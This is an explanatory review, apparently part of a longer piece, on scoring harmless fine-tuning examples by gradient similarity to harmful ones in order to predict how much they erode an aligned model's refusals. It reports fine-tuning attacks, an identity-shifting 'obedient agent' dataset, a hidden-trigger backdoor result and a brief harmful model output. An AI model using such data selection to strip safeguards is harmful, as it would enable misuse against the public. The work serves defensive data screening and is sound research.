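# Gradient similarity to harmful examples as a predictor of safety loss from benign fine-tuning data

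## Why would harmless training data need a safety score?

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to fit it to a task, style or subject. Most fine-tuning data contains nothing objectionable, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even such data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) then found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that 100 carefully selected harmless examples do far more damage than 100 random ones. It would therefore be useful to find the worst examples before training. One candidate method is gradient similarity, which compares the change an example would make to the model with the change that known harmful examples would make.

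### Aligned models and fine-tuning

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. After this stage it can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions and has no particular tendency to refuse a request for malware. Developers therefore add a second stage, called alignment. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between responses and train the model towards the preferred kind. A model trained in these ways to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests is called an aligned model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), went through both procedures and has become the standard test model in this research.

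Anyone can download Llama 2 and alter its parameters. With a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer uploads training examples, the company trains the model, and the customer can use the result but can't see its parameters. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2024) warned in a policy brief that this service brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the service also lets the company inspect the data before training, and a safety score would be most useful at that stage.

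### Loss, gradient and a single update

Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs of an instruction and a target response, and it raises the probability that the model assigns to the targets. The loss measures how far the model still has to go. For an example z with instruction i and response tokens c₁ to c_T, it is

ℓ(z; θ) = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | i, c₁ … cₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together. If the model were certain of every token in the response, the loss would be zero, and it grows as the response becomes less probable.

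The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(z; θ), is the vector of changes to the parameters that would most quickly raise the loss on the example. Training moves against it. In the simplest form of training, one step on one example gives new parameters

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ),

where the learning rate η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

In one harmless example from the conference version of the paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), the instruction is to name the three primary colors, and the response is red, blue and yellow. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 25% where it should appear. The loss there is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Suppose also that the model has only two parameters and that the gradient is (2, −1), so raising the first parameter raises the loss and raising the second lowers it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update subtracts 0.02 from the first parameter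 and adds 0.01 to the second. The loss falls by roughly 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05, and the probability of "red" rises to a little over 26%. A real training run does the same with billions of parameters and all the tokens of the response, and averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each step.

The parameters that this procedure changes using questions about color also produce the model's response to every other prompt, including its refusal to explain how to build a bomb. An update that makes a direct answer more probable for one prompt can therefore make direct answers more probable for others.

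### What ordinary instruction data did to refusal

Qi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with two widely used instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) contains 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and was used to turn a base model into an assistant. Dolly contains about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. To imitate a user who takes no precautions, Qi and colleagues searched both datasets for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples before training, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. This affects how to interpret the results, because the removed examples might have helped to preserve refusal.

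To test the models, the team gathered 330 harmful requests, some from existing collections and some generated by language models. The set, now called HEx-PHI, has 30 requests in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the harmfulness score is the average rating. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that a model answers harmfully, which here means the share of responses that GPT-4 rated 5. The team also trained both models on 100 explicitly harmful examples from a collection of hostile test conversations published by Anthropic. He et al. later reused these examples under the name Pure-Bad.

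| Model | Training data | Harmfulness score, before and after | ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.82 | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
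| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 1.06 → 4.54 | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting figures differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's request). The team kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, even with far more examples and updates. One pass through the cleaned Alpaca set in batches of 128 updates Llama-2-7B-Chat about 390 times. Ten harmful examples brought the same model to an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.0% in five updates, though at a higher learning rate. Still, a well-meaning user who followed Meta's recommended settings would have ended up with a model that fully complied with about one harmful request in six.

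Changing those settings could make the safety loss much worse. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate to 46.4%. Longer training did not have this effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five, and Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting had by then made the model's answers worse in general, including its harmful ones. With every harmless dataset, both models lost more of their refusals on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other categories. A score based only on the data will therefore leave some of the variation in safety loss unexplained.

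Qi and colleagues offer two conjectures about the cause. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be inherently in tension, so that training for one erodes the other. Neither conjecture identifies which of the 50,000 Alpaca examples matter, and the experiment could not do so because it measured the effect of the whole set at once. Qi and colleagues also warned that an attacker might search for the entirely harmless data that most weakens a model's safety.

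He et al. continued the search using Alpaca and Dolly, and added GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. GSM8K's answers are easy to check, so an experimenter can test both whether a subset of the data still teaches the task and whether it weakens refusal.

### How the count of harmful answers depends on the judge

An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless we know how the responses were judged. The method that takes the least compute searches each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an", and counts every response that contains none of them as a successful attack. This keyword method came with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and others released in 2023. Alternatively, a second language model can read the request and the response and give a rating.

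He and colleagues applied both methods to the same responses. After training on Pure-Bad, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 95.3% on AdvBench by keyword matching and 65.8% with GPT-3.5 as judge. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal as a success, while the judge's figure counts only responses rated 5, which must give detailed help with the request. Under He and colleagues' rubric, a response that merely repeats the request, or opens agreeably and then gives no details, gets a 2. Such responses, like those rated 3 or 4, count as successes by keyword but failures by rating. The gap between the two figures is roughly 150 of the 520 responses. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether the model still refuses, and the lower for judging how often it gives usable instructions.

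Keyword matching overstates harm in some cases and understates it in others. On their own test set, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, after fine-tuning on Alpaca, scored 44.6% by keyword matching and 31.8% with GPT-4 as judge. After training on ten harmful examples, it scored 77.0% by keyword matching and 88.8% with GPT-4. In one of their examples, a model asked for an article linking vaccines to autism wrote one concluding that no such link exists. Keyword matching classified it as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. In another, a model explained how to attack a website, but keyword matching classified the response as a refusal because it ended by calling the attack "illegal" and "unethical".

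A judge model also makes mistakes, though fewer of this kind. Four of the paper's authors rated 400 responses by hand and compared their ratings with GPT-4's. On the five-point scale, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.54. When they reduced the ratings to harmful or not harmful, kappa rose to 0.79. The check is reasonable, but the raters were testing their own judge, and the result doesn't show how accurate GPT-3.5 is with a different rubric.

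The choice of test requests also affects the results. The Alpaca-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 16.1% on the 330 policy-based requests but only 5.2% on AdvBench, scored by keyword. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat has a harmfulness score of 4.54 in Qi and colleagues' paper, 3.7 in He and colleagues', and 3.55 in Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. Because test sets, judges and training settings vary across these papers, a difference between two studies may come from the measurement, even though a difference of the same size between two training sets within one study can be informative.

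### Why filters that read the text miss the problem

The obvious safeguard is to screen the training file, and OpenAI was already doing so when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments. They reported that this screening flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 instructions and 21 of the responses. But when GPT-4 was given the usage policy and asked to rate the same examples, it gave all of them a 5, the highest harmfulness score. So for openly harmful data, the problem was the filters of the time, and better classifiers could largely fix it.

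Later results support this. Guan and colleagues tested three content moderation models on 100 harmful training examples. LlamaGuard flagged 91, GraniteGuard 94 and WildGuard 95. The same models flagged none of 100 harmless examples that Guan and colleagues had selected for their power to weaken refusal. These classifications were correct, since the examples are harmless and a careful human reader would pass them too. A stricter filter would only throw out good data at random.

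Qi and colleagues had already built an intermediate case: ten examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent instructions, such as explaining gravity. Neither GPT-4 nor any moderation tool they tried flagged any of the ten. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an ASR of 87.3%. A person reading these examples might wonder what they were for, but would have no such reason to question a selection from Alpaca.

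A developer can reduce the problem without a score by mixing refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, the attack success rate (ASR) of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of safety examples brought no further gain. A developer can also test the model after training and withhold it if it fails. This requires a full training run each time, doesn't show which examples to remove, and may miss deliberate sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a model that complied with 4.2% of harmful requests as written, but with 63.3% when they appended three nonsense words.

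A text filter has no information about the model, so it cannot determine whether a harmless example will weaken refusal. That depends on the model's initial parameters and the direction in which training on the example moves them. A developer with access to the parameters can approximate this movement before training begins by computing the gradient of the loss on each example and reversing its sign.

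## How is a training example scored by its gradient?

A gradient score estimates how much one training step on a harmless example would raise the probability of a known harmful response. To measure this directly, a researcher would have to take the step, test the altered model, and restore the original parameters for each example. For Alpaca, that would mean testing about 50,000 altered models. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change from gradients at the original parameters, without altering the model.

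### From one update to a dot product

Call the harmless candidate z and the harmful example z′. The harmful example pairs a dangerous request with a response that complies, so a lower loss on z′ means that the model has become more likely to give that response. Close to the current parameters θ, the loss on z′ is almost a linear function of the parameters. After a small move to new parameters θ′, it is therefore

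ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ).

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

Here the move is one training step on the candidate, so θ′ − θ = −η∇ℓ(z; θ). Substituting this into the expansion and rearranging gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩,

where the angle brackets are another way of writing the dot product. The predicted drop in loss on the harmful example is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Since η is the same for every candidate, the dot product alone is enough to rank them.

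A step on the candidate makes the harmful response more probable if the dot product is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a harmful example has the gradient (1, −3), and recall that the question about the three primary colors had an invented gradient of (2, −1). The dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the color question lowers the loss on the harmful response by about 0.05. If the harmful gradient were (1, 3) instead, the dot product would be −1 and the loss would rise by about 0.01.

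### TracIn and LESS

The formula comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which presents TracIn, a method for finding which training examples led a trained model to a particular prediction. The ideal version of TracIn adds up how much the loss on a test example falls each time training uses a given training example. If every update uses one example, the sum of these totals across all training examples exactly equals the change in the loss on the test example over training.

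The ideal version requires knowing the test example while training is still going on. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replaced each fall with the dot product above and computed it only at a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)⟩,

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that stage. An older technique, influence functions, estimates what would happen if one removed an example and retrained, but it also needs the curvature of the loss, which is very expensive to compute for a large model. TracIn needs only gradients. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that the formula makes sense for an example outside the training set, where it estimates the effect the example would have had at each checkpoint. A developer can therefore use it on data that the model has not yet trained on.

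*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to choose training data. Given a few examples of a task, the method searches a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for the 5% whose updates would most lower the loss on that task. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 points on three benchmarks after training on the selected data, against 46.0 after training on a random 5%. Scoring the examples requires checkpoints from training, but the later checkpoints depend on the selected data. The method therefore trains first on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saves a checkpoint after each pass, and computes the gradients at those checkpoints.

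Mengzhou Xia then worked with He and Henderson to adapt the method to safety. They replaced the examples of a useful skill with examples of harmful requests answered in full. They also dropped the preliminary training and the checkpoints, and computed every gradient at the aligned model's original parameters, so their score covers only the start of training.

The LESS experiments give some reason to worry about this simplification. When Xia and colleagues skipped the preliminary training and took gradients from the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, the selected data gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, hardly better than random selection. They also had to use the formula for plain gradient descent in that test, but this probably explains little of the shortfall, since in a separate comparison with preliminary training the plain formula reached 49.7 and their usual one 50.5. But results on benchmark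 skills may be a poor guide to refusal. An aligned model already refuses at the start of fine-tuning and can lose much of that behavior within a few updates, as Qi and colleagues showed with ten harmful examples, so the gradients at the start may matter more here.

### Why scale the gradients?

The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A candidate can therefore get a high score because its gradient points in a harmful direction, or largely because its gradient is long. Longer responses tend to have shorter gradients. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the response tokens instead of summing it, so an example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel, and their average tends to shrink as the number of tokens grows. Independent random noise in the token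 gradients would produce this pattern, but Xia and colleagues doubt that explanation because the words of a response depend on one another.

In their experiments, the raw dot product favored short examples so strongly that it made the selection worse. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the selected examples averaged 19 tokens, compared with 105 for random ones. Training on them gave a score of 37.4, below the 38.9 from random data. When gradients were scaled to a norm of one, the selected examples averaged 101 tokens and the score rose to 41.5. He et al. found the same preference for short sequences and scaled their gradients in the same way. In Guan et al.'s data, over 90% of the examples with the largest gradient norms had exceptionally short answers.

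Scaling also stops an example with a very large gradient from dominating, whatever the length of its text. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a few outlying examples have very large gradients, which makes the raw dot product overestimate their influence.

Scaling also discards the length of the gradient, which matters because an example with a longer gradient moves the parameters further, at least under plain gradient descent. The scaled score compares only gradient directions and no longer estimates the size of the loss drop. Xia and colleagues do not regard the preference for short examples as a fault in the original formula. They think some tokens of a long response help with the target task and others don't, so selecting individual tokens would be ideal, but this takes too much computation for a large model.

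For safety, the evidence favors scaling. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related score that compares a candidate's update with the parameter changes from whole training runs on harmful and on safety data. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on subsets of Dolly ranked by this score. The attack success rate (ASR) was 68.7 percentage points higher for the riskiest subset than for the least risky. Without scaling, the gap was 12.5 points.

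### Why only the first ten tokens?

He et al. compute the loss over only the first ten tokens of the response. A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and a response that begins by listing steps rarely turns into one. The opening is therefore often enough to tell whether the model is refusing, whereas the gradient of a long response mostly reflects its subject and wording. In an ablation that varied the number of tokens used for scoring, fine-tuning on the top-scoring subset gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five.

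Truncating the response also removes part of the length problem, because all responses of at least ten tokens now contribute the same number of tokens. But the score then leaves out anything later in the response. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the full document for this reason in *Follow the Gradient*. They found that truncation worked on a mathematics benchmark, but judged it risky and unlikely to carry over to longer documents. Their concern seems most serious for data in which a long passage of reasoning or code precedes the part that matters. For a short question answered by either a refusal or a list of steps, ten tokens may well be enough.

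With both choices in place, each example is represented by the vector

g(z) = ∇ℓ₁₀(z; θ) / ‖∇ℓ₁₀(z; θ)‖,

where ℓ₁₀ is the loss over the first ten response tokens and the double bars denote the length of a vector.

### The anchor sets and the two formulas

By default, He and colleagues use ten Pure-Bad examples, all about illegal activities, as the harmful anchor set. The safe anchor set pairs the same ten instructions with refusals, which an aligned model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat can write. Some of these refusals are nearly uniform and begin with the same stock phrase, while others vary more, for instance by giving reasons for not answering.

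He and colleagues average the vectors in each set:

g_harm = (1/|D_harm|) Σ g(z), summed over the harmful anchors z in D_harm,

g_safe = (1/|D_safe|) Σ g(z), summed over the safe anchors z in D_safe.

The unidirectional score of a candidate is its similarity to the harmful average alone,

S_uni(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩,

and the bidirectional score subtracts its similarity to the safe average,

S_bi(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

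The top subset is then the 100 candidates with the highest scores.

Averaging the anchor gradients reduces computation without changing a candidate's average similarity to the anchors, because its dot product with the average equals the average of its dot products with the individual anchors. With ten harmful and ten safe anchors, comparing each of 50,000 candidates with every anchor takes a million dot products, each over billions of coordinates if the gradients are uncompressed. Comparing each candidate with only the two averages, g_harm and g_safe, takes 100,000, however many anchors there are. Subtracting g_safe from g_harm beforehand halves that to 50,000, since ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩ = ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩.

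Most of the computing time goes to producing the gradients, because every candidate example needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. Computing compressed gradients took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and the final selection took less than a minute.

Averaging loses the differences between anchors. A candidate whose gradient closely matches one of ten harmful examples but opposes the other nine gets a low score. LESS avoids this by keeping a separate average for each subtask and scoring a candidate by its best match. He and colleagues use a single harmful average drawn from one category of harm, and they suspect that mixing categories would make it noisier. This is plausible because the average of vectors of length one is shorter than one unless they all point the same way, so anchors that point in different directions leave only a weak common direction.

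The safe anchors address a different problem. The gradient of a harmful example reflects more than the harm, including the request's topic and the use of English in the response. Training on a harmless example can make text with these other features more likely without making compliance more likely relative to refusal. He and colleagues noted that lowering the loss on harmful responses may not be the same as raising the ASR, and in their first experiments the lowest unidirectional scores did not identify safe data.

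Probabilities show more exactly what the subtraction does. Take one dangerous instruction with a harmful response and a refusal, and use the loss that adds up over tokens. The loss on the refusal minus the loss on the harmful response equals log(p_harm / p_refuse), the logarithm of the odds of the harmful response against the refusal. One training step on z raises this quantity by approximately

η (⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z_harm; θ)⟩ − ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z_safe; θ)⟩).

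This is the bidirectional score before scaling and averaging. The unidirectional score corresponds to only the first term, so it tracks the probability of the harmful response but not that of the refusal.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the model has just two parameters, the harmful anchor average is (0.8, 0.6), and the safe anchor average is (0.8, −0.6). Both have length one. Their first coordinates are equal and represent what the harmful responses and refusals have in common, such as the topic of the request. Their second coordinates have opposite signs, with a positive value when a gradient's update favors complying and a negative value when it favors refusing.

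Four harmless candidates, also of length one, get these scores:

| Candidate gradient | Similarity to harmful anchor (unidirectional score) | Similarity to safe anchor | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

The difference between the anchors is (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, −0.6) = (0, 1.2). The first coordinate cancels, so each bidirectional score is 1.2 times the candidate's second coordinate, which is its component along the axis from refusing to complying.

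The candidate (1, 0) has the second-highest unidirectional score. A step on it makes the harmful response and the refusal more probable by the same factor. The odds between them don't change, so its bidirectional score is zero.

The example (−0.6, 0.8) has the lowest unidirectional score of the four, so someone using that score to find safe data would choose it first. A step on it has no predicted effect on the harmful response, but its similarity to the safe anchor is −0.96, so the step raises the loss on the refusal. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.0096, which shifts the odds towards the harmful response by roughly 1%. The example (0.6, 0.8) produces the same shift but has the highest unidirectional score. The bidirectional score ranks these two equally and puts (0, 1), a pure push towards compliance, above both.

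Real gradients have billions of dimensions, so two of them are usually almost perpendicular. He and colleagues measured cosine similarities to the harmful examples of about 0.05 for list-formatted data and 0.01 for GSM8K, while random selections averaged −0.04. Subtracting the safe anchor from the harmful one removes only what the two sets of responses share. If the harmful responses tend to be numbered lists and the refusals are apologies in ordinary sentences, the difference between the anchors contains a direction for list formatting as well as one for compliance, and the score cannot separate the two.

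### Where real training departs from the derivation

The derivation assumes one small step of plain gradient descent on a single example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes both plain gradient descent and single-example batches as unrealistic in practice. He et al. train on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five passes, or 25 updates. The gradients used in the score are exact for the first update, but the parameters have already changed by the second.

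The approximation can be very accurate for a single step, because its error is of the order of the squared step size and fine-tuning steps are small. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. But that network had only 240,000 parameters, and they recomputed the gradients as training went on. Their result therefore supports the formula at each step but doesn't show how well gradients from the start predict a whole run.

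Gradients can change considerably over a training run. Xia and colleagues selected better data with four checkpoints than with one (49.3 against 47.8 on average), and they infer that gradients shift most at the beginning of instruction tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes that relying on selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. He and colleagues use only one checkpoint and suggest adding more as future work.

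Safety also doesn't decline in proportion to how far the parameters move. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked its movement along a "danger direction", the overall parameter change produced by training on harmful data. The model moved quickly in this direction at first, but its safety score, assigned by a separate rating model, fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed and the score fell below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar pattern. A gradient score computed at the start of training can still rank examples correctly if the same examples keep pushing the model in the same direction, but it can't predict how many of them the model can be trained on before its safety collapses.

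Each training step averages the gradients in its batch, so to first order each example contributes its own dot product divided by the batch size. The divisor is the same for every example, so batching doesn't change the ranking. However, He and colleagues found that the top 100 GSM8K examples did much more damage in batches of 10 or 20 than in batches of 50. They suggest that small batches match a score based on individual examples more closely. A simpler possible explanation is that smaller batches mean more updates if the number of passes stays the same, which could account for the difference.

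The optimizer can matter more, because it can change the direction of a step. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares and uses them to rescale each coordinate. Near the start of training, Adam moves every parameter by roughly the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient coordinate matters. The color question's gradient (2, −1) then acts like (1, −1). For a harmful example with gradient (1, 1.5), the plain formula gives a dot product of 0.5, which implies that the harmful response becomes more probable. With Adam's rescaling, the dot product is −0.5, which implies that it becomes less probable. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, ignoring Adam lowered scores by less than one point on average, so such reversals may be uncommon or may largely balance out across many examples.

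Scoring examples one at a time also assumes that their effects add up. Two identical examples get the same score, and the formula predicts that training on both will have twice the effect of training on one. Xia and colleagues consider this unlikely. The 100 highest-scoring examples may therefore include many near-copies, whose combined effect is smaller than the sum of their scores.

The formula predicts a loss, while the ASR counts responses. Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss on a task did not always bring higher accuracy. This mismatch can also occur with refusal, because He and colleagues generate test responses by always taking the most probable next token. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and with a numbered list 1% of the time. Training could raise the list's probability from 1% to 20%, and the recorded response would still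 be a refusal. Once that probability passes 50%, the same request counts as a successful attack.

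## Do the highest-scoring harmless examples weaken refusal more than random or harmful ones?

He and colleagues tested the ranking by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmless examples with the highest bidirectional scores. This weakened refusal far more than fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the same dataset. The top-scoring examples from Alpaca weakened refusal about as much as 100 harmful examples did, and those from Dolly somewhat less on average. But the ranking depended heavily on the anchors. Without safe anchors, the lowest-scoring examples weakened refusal as much as the highest-scoring ones, or far more.

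### The design of the main experiment

He and colleagues filtered Alpaca and Dolly by keyword, as Qi and colleagues had done, then scored the remaining examples with their default ten illegal-activities anchors. They took the top 100 examples from each dataset and trained all the model's parameters on those examples alone, in batches of 20, for five passes, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

They trained the same model in the same way on 100 random examples, the 100 Pure-Bad examples, and 100 examples chosen by hidden-state similarity, which compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients. They also trained it on each full dataset, for one pass in batches of 128. Each model answered the 520 AdvBench requests, and the main attack success rate (ASR) is again the share of answers that GPT-3.5 rated 5.

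Every figure is an average over five runs. For a selected subset, the 100 examples stay the same across runs, so the spread reflects only the randomness of training. For the random baseline, each run uses a new draw of 100 examples, so the spread also reflects which examples were drawn. Answer sampling adds nothing to the spread because the model always output its most probable next token. With ordinary sampling instead, the results varied by only about 2% or less.

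One hundred examples are about 0.2% of Alpaca and 0.7% of Dolly, so the experiment tests only the extreme end of the ranking. It can't show whether the example ranked 5,000th is riskier than the one ranked 25,000th, which a developer would need to know before choosing a cutoff.

### Selected examples against random ones

The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Training data | ASR by GPT-3.5 rating (%) | ASR by keyword (%) |
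|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pure-Bad | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 95.3 ± 1.2 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 13.0 ± 8.6 | 18.7 ± 11.3 |
| Alpaca, top 100 by gradient | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 95.8 ± 2.4 |
| Alpaca, top 100 by hidden state | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 94.6 ± 2.5 |
| Alpaca, full dataset | 34.6 ± 9.2 | 43.6 ± 8.7 |
| Dolly, random 100 | 8.2 ± 5.0 | 14.4 ± 7.2 |
| Dolly, top 100 by gradient | 53.3 ± 17.4 | 74.4 ± 21.4 |
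| Dolly, top 100 by hidden state | 31.8 ± 6.0 | 46.1 ± 7.8 |
| Dolly, full dataset | 44.8 ± 8.2 | 60.7 ± 11.7 |

After training on random Alpaca examples, the model gave a fully harmful answer to about 68 of the 520 requests, compared with about 346 after training on the gradient-selected examples. With Dolly examples, the numbers were about 43 and 277.

These gaps are far too large to come from chance variation between runs. The standard error of an average over five runs is the standard deviation divided by √5, so the standard error is about 4.6 points for the Alpaca gap of 53.5 percentage points and about 8.1 for the Dolly gap of 45.1. The Dolly result varies much more between runs, though. Its standard deviation of 17.4 means that runs on the same 100 examples often ended 15 or 20 points apart, so a developer who trained once on this subset could see a moderate or a severe loss of safety.

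The selected Alpaca examples did nearly twice as much damage as the full Alpaca dataset. One pass through the full dataset makes about 390 updates instead of 25, but the model trains on each selected example only once, in a batch with 127 others that mostly push it in other directions. On Dolly, the selected examples did only 8.5 points more damage than the full dataset, with a standard error of 8.6, so the two may well be equally harmful. If so, 25 updates on the selected examples did roughly as much damage as about 114 updates on all of Dolly.

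The training settings probably raised all these figures. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca-trained model failed to refuse 5.2% of the AdvBench requests by keyword matching, while He and colleagues report 43.6% for the same dataset, model and test. He and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ in Qi and colleagues' main run. Guan and colleagues, who selected harmless examples by a different score, found that harm grew with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest a lower rate as a simple protection. The comparison between selected and random subsets is still fair because both had the same settings, but more cautious settings would probably reduce the safety loss from either.

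### Can harmless data do more damage than harmful data?

He and colleagues state that their selected data sometimes does more damage than explicitly harmful data. In their main results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this happened with one subset, the Alpaca examples chosen by hidden-state similarity. The model trained on them reached 71.0%, against 65.8% for Pure-Bad, and the difference is probably real given a standard error of about 1.6 points. Gradient selection at best matched Pure-Bad. It was 0.7 points ahead on Alpaca, with a standard error of 2.8, and averaged 12.5 points behind on Dolly, although the Dolly runs varied so much that one or two of them may have matched Pure-Bad.

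He and colleagues raised the attack success rate above 70% by selecting harmless examples by their hidden states. Their gradient method reached 66.5% on Alpaca and 53.3% on Dolly. Their abstract gives the figure of more than 70% without naming the selection method, and later writers have credited it to gradients. Reddy and colleagues, for instance, write that 100 harmless examples whose gradients align with those of harmful examples and point away from those of safe ones raise the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random subset.

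Even the five-point excess may not reflect a greater loss of refusal. By keyword matching, the models trained on Pure-Bad and on the two selected Alpaca subsets all failed to refuse about 95% of the requests, so the difference must come mainly from the quality of the answers. If every answer rated 5 also lacked a refusal phrase, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to about 69% of the unrefused answers from the Pure-Bad model and about 75% of those from the hidden-state model. Detailed answers score higher under the judge's rubric, so training on tidy, complete answers to harmless questions may have taught the model to write in a form that earns a 5 more often.

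The answers also vary in how much help they would give. He and colleagues print the Dolly-trained model's response to a request for a tutorial on manipulating people, which is a list of five items of two or three words each, such as "Use guilt". They deliberately chose milder responses for publication, and others they print are longer, but the example shows that a model can stop refusing harmful requests without giving much useful help.

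Pure-Bad is also only one sample of harmful data, and nobody selected its 100 examples for how much they weaken refusal. The harmless subsets are the 100 highest-scoring examples out of tens of thousands. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to a large pool of harmful examples, which would probably weaken refusal more.

### A replication with other requests and another judge

Guan and colleagues repeated the gradient selection as a baseline for their own method. They used the published code and its anchor sets, but tested the trained models on HEx-PHI, with a version of GPT-4 as judge. They also measured general usefulness with MT-Bench, where a judge model scores responses to 80 ordinary prompts. They averaged each figure over three runs.

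| Training data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | Usefulness, Alpaca | Usefulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 1.13 ± 0.08 | 1.21 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.15 | 2.91 ± 0.25 |
| Top 100, bidirectional score | 3.52 ± 0.08 | 3.40 ± 0.26 | 4.06 ± 0.25 | 4.01 ± 0.33 |
| Full dataset | 1.38 ± 0.16 | 1.61 ± 0.29 | 3.92 ± 0.45 | 3.36 ± 0.24 |

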